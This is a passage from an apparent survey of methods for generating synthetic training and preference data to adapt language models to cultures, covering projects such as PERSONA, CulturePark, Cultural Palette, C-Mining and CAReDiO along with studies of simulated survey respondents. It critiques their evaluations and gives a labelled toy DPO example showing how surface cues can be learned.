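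*From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) examined whether World Values Survey data are enough to adapt a model to a culture. Training on the survey data alone could make the models for different cultures more alike, and it interfered with their factual knowledge. Adding Wikipedia text or scenarios from NormAd, a collection of short stories about social norms, made the models more distinct, and the scenarios helped more. The results varied, and there was a trade-off between distinctiveness, task performance and retained knowledge.

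PLURAL answers part of this objection. It does not train on bare questionnaire items, and its MMLU scores suggest that training preserved factual knowledge, at least in the one country model that the researchers checked. But a story's content matters as well as its format. NormAd's scenarios contain information about local norms that no questionnaire records, and PLURAL's generator had to supply such norms from what it had already learned.

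## Simulating people and conversations between cultures

In PLURAL, a survey respondent has already made the choice, and the model only writes it up. Other projects have the model make the choice too. Their prompts describe a person or a culture, and the model answers, objects or revises in that role, so they don't need a survey answer for each question. This method assumes, as PLURAL largely does not, that the choices a model makes when playing a retired Filipino-American woman, for example, match what such women prefer.

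### A synthetic American public

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to the US population. They wanted to test methods that adapt a model to different users without having to recruit the users again for every test.

The profiles began as anonymised records of individual people, which the US Census Bureau publishes from its American Community Survey. Individual records show which traits occur together, whereas published census totals give the number of retired people and the number born in the Philippines, but rarely the number who are both. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. A program then added personality scores, drawn from the known distribution of a standard psychological test, and chose quirks and mannerisms from a hand-written list. Finally, GPT-4 filled in open-ended parts such as lifestyle.

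This gave 1,586 personas, each described by up to 33 attributes. One is a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager and liberal Democrat who loves gardening and scores low on agreeableness. Another is a ten-year-old Californian who hums while she concentrates and is "too young to have political views". The American Community Survey does not ask about religion or politics, so those attributes, which probably matter most on contested questions, must have come from a later stage.

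The questions came from PRISM. Castricato and colleagues dropped anything shorter than five words or without a question mark, and had GPT-4 remove questions on which it expected little disagreement. That left 3,868 questions, 3,000 for training and 868 held out. They then made each preference pair in four steps:

1. Draw a persona and a question independently of each other.
2. Have GPT-4 answer the question without seeing the persona. This is the dispreferred response.
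3. Show GPT-4 the persona and the answer, and have it explain, in that person's shoes, what does and does not suit them.
4. Have GPT-4 revise the answer to fit the critique without mentioning any of the person's attributes. This is the preferred response.

The questions were deliberately drawn independently of the personas. If older personas mostly asked about pensions, a model could learn to guess the user's age from the topic and adopt the matching opinion. Each of the 1,586 personas received 100 training questions, which gives 158,600 training pairs. A test set of the same size combines questions from the training pool with held-out questions.

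The procedure assumes that the persona prefers the revised answer. When GPT-4 later compared the two answers while playing the persona, it chose the revision 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written the critique and the revision, so this mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

The revision prompt also requires an answer with fewer tokens than the original, and includes the warning that a longer one would make the model "a BAD CHATGPT". If GPT-4 followed this instruction, the preferred response is the shorter one in almost every pair, and DPO could reduce its loss just by training the model to write shorter answers. PLURAL avoids this problem by expanding both answers with the same template. The generic answer is also the rejected one in every pair. Some of the 1,586 personas would surely have been happy with it, so the data exaggerate how much people's preferences differ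 from it.

Castricato and colleagues compared the models' role-playing with that of human participants. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, assigned each person one of 20 personas, and asked them to choose between answers to ten questions as that persona would. They report that GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with the participants', with kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, but elsewhere in the paper they rank GPT-4 below Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large on the same comparison.

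The instructions told participants to set aside their own preferences, so a 25-year-old man may well have answered for the retired gardener. The result shows that people and GPT-4 have similar ideas of what such a woman would like, which could happen if both relied on the same stereotype. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that simulated feedback may not match real preferences. They also suspect that GPT-4 plays Americans well because so many appear in its training data, which is a reason not to expect it to play Zimbabweans as well.

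### Agents from different cultures

Unlike PERSONA, whose characters never interact, *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) makes simulated people from different cultures talk to each other. Li had also led the work on CultureLLM, whose paraphrased survey questions lacked variety. The new team hoped that disagreement between the characters would elicit more varied responses from the model.

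The input was about 4,100 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, each with the target culture's answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the lines for both speakers. One was always Lily, who represented English-speaking culture, and the other was a delegate from one of eight cultures, such as Abdul for the Arabic-speaking world or Javier for the Spanish-speaking one. For example, Abdul defends the statement that making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, while Lily looks for a balance between family expectations and personal happiness. Follow-up prompts had speakers say whether they agreed and whether their culture had anything related, which kept the conversation from becoming repetitive.

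The survey answer constrains the delegate because the prompt presents it as the view of Abdul's culture and instructs him to stick to it. In Li and colleagues' example, he contradicted the Arabic survey answer when the prompt lacked this instruction. This is limited but useful evidence of what the model would have produced from his name and nationality alone.

GPT-4 then extracted the delegate's opinions from the 41,000 dialogues and compared each with the original survey answer. It kept opinions that followed from the answer, discarded irrelevant ones, and rewrote contradictory ones, keeping the new version only if it passed the check. The researchers used embeddings to group similar opinions and kept one at random from each group, which left 41,000 question-and-answer examples. The models learned by imitating these examples, which are not preference pairs because they contain no dispreferred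 response.

The filter improved results on the tests that Li and colleagues cared about most, which were again the detection of hate speech, spam and similar content. The scores below are F1 scores, which reward a model both for finding offending posts and for not accusing innocent ones:

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
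| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After checking against the survey | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

The conversation itself also seems to help. When the researchers skipped the dialogue and asked a model for ten reasons to support each survey answer, the data worked less well in Chinese, Korean and Turkish, even when the stronger GPT-4 wrote the reasons. But content moderation is a poor measure of values, and some tests only loosely match the culture they are used for. For example, one of the five Korean tests consists of English comments from Reddit.

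The trained models also answered a 24-item questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions of culture. Their answers were closer to his country scores than GPT-4's were. In another test, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, then took the same questionnaire. Those who used a CulturePark model did better, but each culture had only two learners per model. Several participants complained that GPT-4 stayed neutral and vague even when told to play a person from the culture.

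In CulturePark, the check that keeps Abdul's opinions accurate also makes them uniform. Some Arab respondents in the survey disagree with the majority about parental pride, but GPT-4 would classify such an opinion as a contradiction and rewrite it. The dialogue adds reasons and examples for a single answer per culture, and the filter removes disagreement within the culture.

### Five continents

*CulturePark* needs a survey answer for every seed. *Cultural Palette* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2024) used no survey answers and relied instead on GPT-4o's portrayal of each continent. It took 7,805 questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o answer each one for Africa, America, Asia, Europe and Oceania. GPT-4o then criticised each answer in light of the other continents' answers and revised it for up to three rounds, stopping early if it rated the answer good enough. Hofstede's dimensions guided the revision,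 and people reviewed the data for ethical problems.

This produced 39,025 answers, and 31,220 preference pairs per continent. The second figure is 7,805 × 4, which suggests that each continent's answer is preferred to the other four continents' answers to the same question. These pairs are better balanced than PERSONA's, because every answer is preferred in one continent's data and dispreferred in the others'. But the scheme treats the continents as if they disagreed about everything. If the African and Asian answers both advise a daughter to move in with her father, each is still preferred to the other in its own continent's data, and training can only separate them by wording or local details.

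Yuan and colleagues trained five models, one per continent, with ORPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. They then merged the models into a single network that weights the continents according to the prompt. When a user asks about Kenya, for example, each continental model writes a draft, and the merged model adapts the drafts to Kenya in its final answer.

One evaluation compared the merged model's answers with the synthetic test answers, so it measured only how well the model had learned what GPT-4o wrote. The more useful test compared the model's answers with real national survey results for 18 countries in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from cross-national polls. A score of 100 means that the model's probabilities for the options exactly match the shares of the country's respondents who chose them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.8 without this training and 75.9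 with the full system. GPT-4o, which had written all the training data, scored 71.9.

However, a method can score well on this measure without tracking public opinion. The strongest competing method scored 73.8, two points below Cultural Palette, but its answers had a correlation of about −0.04 with the survey results, compared with 0.56 for Cultural Palette. Some of the published figures are also unreliable. The 18 country scores for one version of Qwen are identical, to two decimal places, to those for a differently treated Llama, which is almost certainly a copying error.

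### Simulated and real respondents

None of these projects asked members of the simulated groups whether they shared the simulated preferences. Several studies from 2026 come closer to checking this by comparing simulated survey answers with real people's answers.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, chose Singapore because it is a small country whose groups differ. They used 214 questions from the World Values Survey and its 2,012 Singaporean respondents, and defined 98 groups of at least 30 people by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs. They told each model to be a typical member of a group, such as a Chinese Buddhist Singaporean, and scored it on whether it picked that group's most common answer. On 48 of the groups, GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time, and seven small open models averaged 45.0%.

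The open models were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. They answered 48.9% of questions correctly when playing Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, but 38.1% when playing Malays aged 35 to 44.

The open models improved a good deal after training on the most common answers of the 50 other groups. They averaged 62.4% on the 48 groups they had not seen, and one reached 72.0%. Tan and colleagues interpret this as learning to combine the parts of an identity, but a simpler explanation would account for at least some of the gain. The unseen groups answered the same 214 questions, and on 49 of these every group had the same most common answer, so a model could improve just by memorising what Singaporeans usually reply. Holding out questions as well as groups would distinguish between these explanations. The improvement hardly carried over to free-form answers, where the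 win rate against GPT-4.1 rose by about one percentage point. The gap between groups also widened when the researchers measured how far off the wrong answers were instead of counting right ones.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, ran a larger study covering 30 European countries. Two small open models answered 42 questions as each of 685 European Social Survey respondents per country. The full descriptions of respondents used 20 demographic variables, including education, income and political orientation.

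When the prompt gave only age, birth year and gender, the simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation across questions was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, but further details brought no consistent gain. Within each country, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the individuals they were supposed to copy. The model seems to answer for every Portuguese person on the basis of the same general pattern for Portuguese people, whatever else the prompt mentions.

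Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries, without any language model, estimated a country's level more accurately than every simulation did and ranked the countries about as well. Wang also found that a model could rank countries in reverse order when a question gave a numerical scale without labelling its ends in words.

Both models in Wang's study are small, and one is the Llama that Cultural Palette used as a base. Neither is comparable to the GPT-4 models that wrote the synthetic data, so the study's exact figures do not apply to them. Tan and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1 suggests that scale has limited benefits. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found no consistent link in World Values Survey data between disagreement within a country and the accuracy of the simulation, so the worst-simulated countries are not necessarily the most divided.

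### The average and the spread

These studies score different things, and a simulation can do very well on one and fail on another. Suppose 100 people rate the statement that adult children must care for their parents, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The figures are invented:

| Answer | Real people | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
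| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 3.95 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1.72 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Simulation A matches the real average exactly, so it would have no error on a test like GLOBE's. But the total variation distance between its answers and the real ones is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Simulation B matches the most common answer, which is all that Tan and colleagues' accuracy measures. A quarter of the real people reject the duty, but nobody does in either simulation. Preference pairs built from either simulation would therefore include none where someone prefers the paid carer because they reject the duty. A model trained on those pairs could not reach distributional pluralism, however well the training worked.

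In practice, simulations tend to be too narrow. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an evaluation of "digital twins", simulated copies of particular people, in which the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes. Free text can also lack variety. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked a Gemini model 20 times for an Indian metaphor for death and told it to avoid clichés. Seventeen of the answers were about a clay pot that shatters and releases its air into the sky. The image has roots in Indian philosophy, but a generator that repeats it this often will hardly cover the range of views that Indians hold. For success in India, the same model produced stepwells, hand-woven cloth and musical training, so the lack of variety depends on the topic.

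Simulated respondents need to match how people's answers to different questions are related, as well as the spread of answers to each question. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites findings that neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduces the correlations in the World Values Survey, and that models tend to answer too consistently. For example, a real respondent may go to the mosque every week and also want more women in parliament, while a simulated one is more likely to hold traditional views on everything. Preference pairs made from such respondents would teach a model that people who hold one traditional view hold the others too.

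### Personas built from real answers

These personas may be too thin, and a model might do better if it knew what a real person had said. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested this with the World Values Survey in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They took respondents' answers to the questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, turned each answer into a short description of that person's values, and had models answer other survey questions as that person. They tried 12 models on ten countries, most chosen for their extreme positions on the map.

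The method gave more accurate country averages than demographic descriptions did for most combinations of model and country. The largest gains came in countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding the respondent's nationality made only a modest difference to the method's results, but it had a large effect on the demographic personas. This fits Wang's finding that a model given little information about a person's values relies on the country's name.

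The answers were still much less varied than those of real people. A common remedy is to raise the temperature $T$, a setting that makes unlikely answers more likely, but this also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's original probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is that option's number on the scale, and $q_k$ is the adjusted probability. A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO, shifts weight up or down the scale to restore the original average. The researchers chose $T$ for each question using the real answers to all the others. The adjusted distributions matched the human ones much more closely.

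This works for numbers on a scale, but a preference dataset consists of text. A developer could first draw a position from the adjusted probabilities and then have the generator write the pair, which would put some opponents of family duty back into the data. The correction cannot identify which respondents should be opponents, and Abels and colleagues state that a better population average does not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

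Much longer records of a person bring a simulation closer to that individual. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins from more than 500 answers per person, and the twins predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. This was 87.7% of the accuracy obtained by asking the same person twice, since people do not always repeat their own answers. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins with extensive personal data stay too close to the answers the model gives without a persona.

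Giving a model more detail about each person does not necessarily improve its estimates of differences between groups. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), one model's estimates of the gap between political parties were off by 20.5 points when it had a few standard facts about each respondent, and by 29.2 points when it had a summary of the whole persona. A dataset meant to preserve differences between cultures needs accurate estimates of those gaps, perhaps more than it needs accurate simulations of individuals.

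PLURAL's generator does not have to predict anyone's position, which may partly explain the dataset's advantage over PersonaHub's invented characters. But surveys cover a limited list of subjects, and a generator would have to predict people's positions on any others. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) tested such predictions by using the earlier answers of members of a long-running survey panel to simulate their later ones. The simulations did best on questions where people mostly agree and worst on subjective ones where opinions vary or the respondent's view is rare.

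## Generating data from cultural texts

Texts cover far more subjects than value surveys do, and an encyclopaedia article may describe a wedding custom step by step. However, most text from a country is not about its culture, and writers who describe a custom rarely say who approves of it. Developers therefore have to find useful passages and then work out what preference, if any, they support.

### Finding passages that do not line up

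Earlier projects mostly had people or language models pick out the cultural passages. *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects them by where their embeddings lie in the space of a multilingual embedding model. Articles on mathematics in Chinese, German and English lie near one another because they describe the same thing. *Jianghu*, a Chinese term for a particular social and moral order in ancient China, has no close counterpart elsewhere, so texts about it lie mostly near other Chinese texts. Developers usually regard such misalignment between languages as a defect, but *C-Mining* uses it to identify the passages worth keeping.

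The raw material was Wikipedia, with three million entries in English and one million each in Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. The first stage handles one language at a time:

1. A program discards entries such as dates, numbers and measurements.
2. The embedding model converts the title and first paragraph of each remaining entry into a point, and a clustering algorithm sorts the points by broad theme.
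3. Within each cluster, the method keeps entries whose average distance to their five nearest neighbours is below the median. This removes isolated oddities.
4. A coherence score favours connected accounts over bare definitions and lists.

For an article with $n$ paragraphs, the coherence score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sum_{k} S_{ik}}$$

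where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between paragraphs $i$ and $j$. The score is high when every paragraph is about equally similar to all the others. But its maximum is $\log n$, so it also rises with length. Five paragraphs that match perfectly score 1.61, while twenty loosely related ones, with a similarity of only 0.2 to each other, score about 2.84. As published, the formula therefore favours long articles, which tend to be about well-documented subjects.

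The second stage pools the surviving entries from all six languages and clusters them again. It keeps a cluster $G$ if it contains at least five entries and one language $l$ dominates it:

$$\gamma(G, l) = \frac{\text{number of entries in } G \text{ written in } l}{\text{number of entries in } G} > 0.8$$

A cluster of ten articles passes if at least nine are in Japanese. Zeng and colleagues use the titles and opening paragraphs of the articles in clusters that pass as seeds, which they call "culture points".

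Language is a rough substitute for culture, since a Spanish cluster may come from Madrid or Mexico City. English is even harder to tie to one culture. Zeng and colleagues sampled more English text partly to catch Hindi or Arabic concepts described in English, but they also say that the English seeds are specific to the English-speaking world. An English-only cluster about Indian weddings would pass the test and be labeled as English.

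A bigger problem for preference data is that C-Mining looks for concepts that other languages lack, and every language has articles on marriage, work and old age. These articles probably match closely enough across languages for the method to discard them, even though people's values differ a great deal on such subjects. C-Mining therefore seems better suited to finding cultural knowledge than values.

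### What better seeds are worth

To make training examples, a generator (Qwen3-235B) receives the most central terms of a cluster together, so that it can use the relationships between them. It writes multiple-choice questions, true-or-false statements and short-answer questions. The dataset has 50,000 of these, each with one correct answer.

Zeng and colleagues had professional linguists with native-level command of each language rate the seeds for cultural specificity. A term got one point each for belonging to a single group, needing explanation for outsiders, being easily misunderstood abroad, and being absent from the global vocabulary. Technical jargon scored zero. C-Mining's seeds scored higher than those of CultureAtlas, an earlier collection, in all six languages. But the scale doesn't measure how common something is within a culture, so a forgotten village rite could get full marks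 while a belief that nearly everyone in the country holds could get none if people elsewhere hold it too.

A better test kept the rest of the procedure the same and changed only the seeds. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on two tests of cultural knowledge:

| Seeds | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.62 | 82.63 |
| Random Wikipedia entries | 43.31 | 81.13 |
| First stage only | 44.83 | 83.38 |
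| Both stages | 46.98 | 85.81 |

Examples written from random entries made the model slightly worse on both tests but helped on two others. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which supports the idea that misalignment between languages is a useful signal.

C-Mining's advantage over other cultural datasets is less clear. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, C-Mining raised the CulturalBench-Hard score from 34.75 to 40.78. Training on CultureBank, which collects cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit, raised it to 40.13. The difference is about eight questions out of 1,228.

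Zeng and colleagues also varied the 0.8 threshold. Results were best at 0.8 and fell to the untrained level at 1.0, which they attributed to overly strict filtering. But by the published formula, a threshold of 1.0 selects nothing, because no cluster can have a share greater than one. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether clusters in a single language make worse seeds.

The 150-fold saving claimed in the abstract applies only to finding the seeds. For a million entries, or about 500 million tokens, Zeng and colleagues estimate a cost of $11.20 in rented computing, compared with $1,750 for GPT-4o and more than $50,000 for people paid five cents an entry. These figures exclude the cost of writing the 50,000 examples with a 235-billion-parameter model. A laboratory that can train a model can afford $1,750, so the quality of the seeds is a better argument for C-Mining than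 the saving.

### Typical and distinctive

In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether a dataset captures the core of a culture (*representativeness*) and whether it separates that culture from similar ones (*distinctiveness*). In their examples, gender equality is an important topic but too widely shared to distinguish one country from another, while tea culture is recognisably Chinese but reveals little about values. Filial piety meets both criteria for China.

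Unlike C-Mining, CAReDiO does not retrieve any passages. It starts from a list of questions on cultural topics and relies on what a language model has already absorbed from text. For a target culture $c$ and $K$ other cultures, it looks for the questions $x$ and responses $y$ with the highest values of

$$p_c(x,y) - \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{c_k}(x,y)$$

Here $p_c(x,y)$ is how probable the example is in the target culture, the sum averages its probability over the other cultures, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. Nobody knows these probabilities, so Yao and colleagues replace each part with a score that a model can compute.

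The representativeness score is

$$\Delta_c(y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

This score measures how much the response raises the probability a model assigns to the example coming from culture $c$. If a model gives Japan a probability of 0.2 after reading the question and 0.8 after reading the response, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. CAReDiO averages this score over a group of simulated raters: 15 ordinary people with varied backgrounds, three experts on the culture and three researchers who study several cultures.

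This score seems to measure how recognisable an answer is more than how representative it is. An answer that almost every Japanese person would endorse scores zero if many Koreans and Italians would endorse it too, because it leaves the probability unchanged. An answer that mentions a kimono may score well whatever it recommends. The consensus is also among simulated people, so it has all the weaknesses of such simulations. Yao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, higher-scoring responses produce larger updates during training. That would make the data efficient, but it doesn't show that the updates go in the right direction.

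For distinctiveness, a model writes one answer for the target culture and one for each of the others. CAReDiO compares the candidate's embedding with theirs to estimate $\phi$, the probability that the candidate does not come from another culture. The published score, rearranged, is

$$\Gamma = \phi \log\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha} + \phi\log\phi + (1-\phi)\log(1-\phi)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the target culture. The last two terms reward certainty in either direction, and the first determines which direction wins. If $\alpha$ is one third, the first term vanishes and an answer with $\phi = 0.1$ scores exactly the same as one with $\phi = 0.9$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the scores are about −0.17 and 1.03, as intended. The formula therefore needs a small $\alpha$ to favour distinctive answers.

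The total score is a weighted sum of $\Delta$, $\Gamma$ and a bonus for being unlike the other examples in the dataset. The optimisation then runs as a loop:

1. The model answers a question in several roles from the target culture. It also sees answers from other cultures, as an incentive to be different.
2. CAReDiO scores the candidates and keeps the best.
3. The model sees all the candidates with their scores and rewrites the question to make high-scoring answers more likely.
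4. The new question goes back to step 1.

The loop does not change the model's parameters, so it also works with models that developers can reach only through a paid interface. The first round brings most of the improvement.

### How much CAReDiO adds

Yao and colleagues generated data for 15 cultures and trained on 1,000 examples for each in their main comparison. The abstract mentions "as few as 200" because the highest-scoring examples contribute most. The table gives averages over five tests, with 1-to-5 ratings converted to a hundred-point scale:

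| Model | Untrained | Role-play prompt only | Trained with CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.18 | 59.44 | 62.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.76 | 68.62 | 70.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.10 | 72.35 | 73.37 |

A role-play prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person from the culture, accounts for most of the gain over the untrained model. CAReDiO adds another one to three points. For Qwen, about two thirds of this extra gain comes from ratings of free-form answers to PRISM's questions. On the two tests based on real opinion surveys, CAReDiO beat the role-play prompt by only 0.4 and 0.3 points. Native annotators from the United States, China, Japan and Poland preferred CAReDiO's answers to the alternatives, but there were only three annotators per country.

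Yao and colleagues ran a check that PLURAL's evaluation lacked. They trained separate models for China, Japan and South Korea and scored each against all three countries' survey answers. With CAReDiO's data, a model matched its own country's most common answers 5.3 points more often, on average, than the other two countries'. With CulturePark's simulated conversations, the difference was 2.4 points, and the Chinese model matched China's answers no better than the other two countries'. The distinctiveness score seems to produce models that differ in the intended way, though not by much.

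### Writing for a particular task

A general description of a culture may not help a model do a specific task in that culture. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, point out that a survey question about the importance of family does little to prepare a model to spot offensive comments, so their system, CultureManager, starts with the task.

The method takes a task name, a list of cultures and a small set of unlabelled inputs, which in the experiments were 10% of each task's data. For each culture, GPT-4o writes search queries, some about the task in that culture and others about the culture in general. A search agent fetches web pages and summarises them. GPT-4o then writes examples in the format of the task, half positive and half negative, with instructions to stay close to the retrieved material and imitate the style of the sample inputs. This gives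 about 1,000 labelled examples per culture. Each culture gets its own LoRA adapter, and the base model chooses an adapter for each input, or none if no listed culture seems relevant.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten detection tasks in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish. Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 across the five cultures was 40.3 without training, 47.9 with CultureLLM's rewritten survey questions and 54.9 with CultureManager. Using only the general cultural queries worked about as well in every language except Spanish. Much of the advantage may therefore come from practising the test's format, as may also be true of PLURAL.

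The published examples show how errors can arise when retrieved text is turned into a dataset. One, written for a task on detecting gender bias in Chinese, describes rural parents who put their sons' schooling first and says this attitude perpetuates inequality. If this criticism of bias carries a positive label, a model could learn to flag anyone who brings the subject up. Another example marks as true the claim that German companies follow rules strictly, which presents a generalisation about Germans as fact. Zhang and colleagues had nobody check individual examples, to save money, and they rely on GPT-4o to keep the retrieved content trustworthy.

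### Wikipedia in thirteen Indian languages

In *UPDESH*, Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset, with about 9.5 million examples in English and 13 Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Assamese and Urdu. About 7.3 million of these are exercises in mathematics, logic and reading rather than cultural material, and a model translated them from English into the Indian languages. The researchers considered translation adequate for these exercises because reasoning depends little on culture.

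The other 2.15 million examples use Wikipedia articles in the target language. Qwen3-235B writes a question or task based on an article and then answers it. The tasks include summaries, dialogues, creative writing and questions that require several steps. For the most explicitly cultural part, the researchers went through Wikipedia's categories for the culture of India and of each state, and sampled 26,800 items on festivals, food, arts, architecture and religious practices. These account for about 374,000 examples (4% of the dataset), or almost exactly one per item in each of the 14 languages.

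Native speakers of five languages checked 2,000 of the generated examples, and only 27 of their roughly 10,000 ratings were zero on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-4o's ratings of the same examples mostly matched theirs on toxic content, but agreement was only 45% to 60% on fluency and on whether a character stayed consistent. Automatic filters had already caught some cruder failures, such as translations into Assamese that came out in Bengali.

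The Wikipedia-based part contributed far more to the results than its size would suggest. When Chitale and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on it alone, the model scored nearly the same as with the full dataset: 59.18 against 59.20 on tests of understanding, and 32.04 against 32.69 on translation and summarisation. With only the translated reasoning data, its translation and summarisation score fell to 1.80. Llama 3.1 8B needed both parts to do well at translation and summarisation.

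GPT-4o judged seven models' answers to practical questions from Indian communities in about 92,000 pairwise comparisons. The model trained on Wikipedia-based data won 52% of its comparisons, and the one trained on translated reasoning won 46%. The published Elo ratings rank these two models in the opposite order. Elo ratings are updated after each comparison, so they depend on the order in which the comparisons are made. Since every model was compared with every other, the win rates are probably a better measure.

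Wikipedia also covers cities better than villages or minority communities, as Chitale and colleagues acknowledge, and the generator cannot ground examples about topics that have no article.

### From demonstrations to pairs

None of these four projects trained on preference pairs:

| Method | Where the cultural content comes from | What the model trained on |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mining | Wikipedia passages specific to one language | Questions with one correct answer |
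| CAReDiO | A model's answers in cultural roles | Questions with one selected answer |
| CultureManager | Web pages found for a task | Inputs with a label |
| UPDESH | Wikipedia articles, plus translated exercises | Instructions with one response |

All of them produce single demonstrations, which a model learns to imitate. Only Yao and colleagues suggest a way to create preference pairs, which is to use CAReDiO's answers from other cultures as dispreferred responses for DPO, but they did not try this.

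The idea is convenient because the answers already exist, but answers from two cultures need not conflict, as with Cultural Palette's continents. In their conference slides, Yao and colleagues give several answers to the question of what a man should provide when he marries. One is a betrothal gift, the wedding expenses and most of the household income. Another is that the couple merge their finances and share their property as equals. A man could give a betrothal gift and still own everything jointly with his wife. Marking the second answer as worse would penalise equal ownership in a culture that may not object to it.

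Consider how one might turn a passage into a pair more carefully. This passage is invented:

> *Oyakoko* is devotion to one's parents. Families traditionally expected the eldest son and his wife to live with his parents and care for them. Many adult children still regard care as a personal duty, while others arrange professional help and visit often.

A generator can take a tension from a cultural passage, such as the one between giving care in person and arranging it, and write a question about it. For example, a daughter who works in Osaka might ask whether she should return to Nagoya, where her widowed father can no longer manage alone. The passage supplies the setting and arguments for both answers, so it can't determine which one to prefer. That preference has to come from another source, such as a survey respondent who strongly agrees that adult children must care for their parents.

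The preferred response then advises her to go home. There are many ways to write the other one:

| Response | Text | Advice | Local words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Go back to Nagoya. *Oyakoko* means being there yourself, and you can look for a new job outside Osaka. | Return | 3 |
| Dispreferred, careless | Keep your job. Hire a good carer for him, and call him every Sunday to see how he is. | Stay | 0 |
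| Dispreferred, careful | Keep your job in Osaka. *Oyakoko* can also mean finding him a good carer in Nagoya and visiting often. | Stay | 3 |

The careless response differs from the preferred one in its advice, but also in its vocabulary. A toy version of DPO shows why this matters. Suppose training can change only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and that the log ratio of a response is

$$h = a\,v + b\,n$$

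where $v$ is 1 if the response advises her to return and 0 if it doesn't, and $n$ is the number of local words. DPO widens the gap between the two log ratios. With the careless response, the gap is $a + 3b$, so each update raises $b$ three times as much as $a$. By the time $a$ has reached 0.5, $b$ is 1.5.

This model now receives two new answers. One advises a daughter to return and contains no local words, so $h$ is 0.5. The other tells her to stay and contains three local words, so $h$ is 4.5. Training has raised the second answer far more than the first, although it contradicts the respondent's view, because the model has learned to detect Japanese names. When training uses the careful response instead, the local words cancel, so the gap is just $a$ and $b$ doesn't change. The answer that advises her to return then has the advantage, with or without Japanese words.

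A real model has billions of adjustable numbers and will learn both cues to some extent, but the loss doesn't indicate which one the developer intended. Researchers can test for surface cues afterwards, but it is easier to keep them out. Cultural Palette's pairs may contain such cues because the African answer is always preferred in the African data, and that answer presumably contains African names. CAReDiO's answers would make the problem worse if a developer used them as Yao and colleagues suggest. Its scores select responses that reveal their culture and are worded differently from answers from elsewhere, and names do both in very few words.

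C-Mining's instructions for multiple-choice questions rule out absurd wrong answers and call for near-misses, stereotypes and confusions between regions. Zeng and colleagues did not write these instructions for DPO, but such answers could also be useful as rejected responses in preference pairs, where each type would teach something different. A near-miss keeps the setting and changes the advice, like the careful response above. A regional confusion, such as a Korean custom in a Japanese household, tests knowledge rather than values. A stereotyped answer might be that the daughter should resign tomorrow because a good child never hesitates. Rejecting that answer in favour of a more thoughtful argument for going home could stop the model from exaggerating the value it is supposed to learn.

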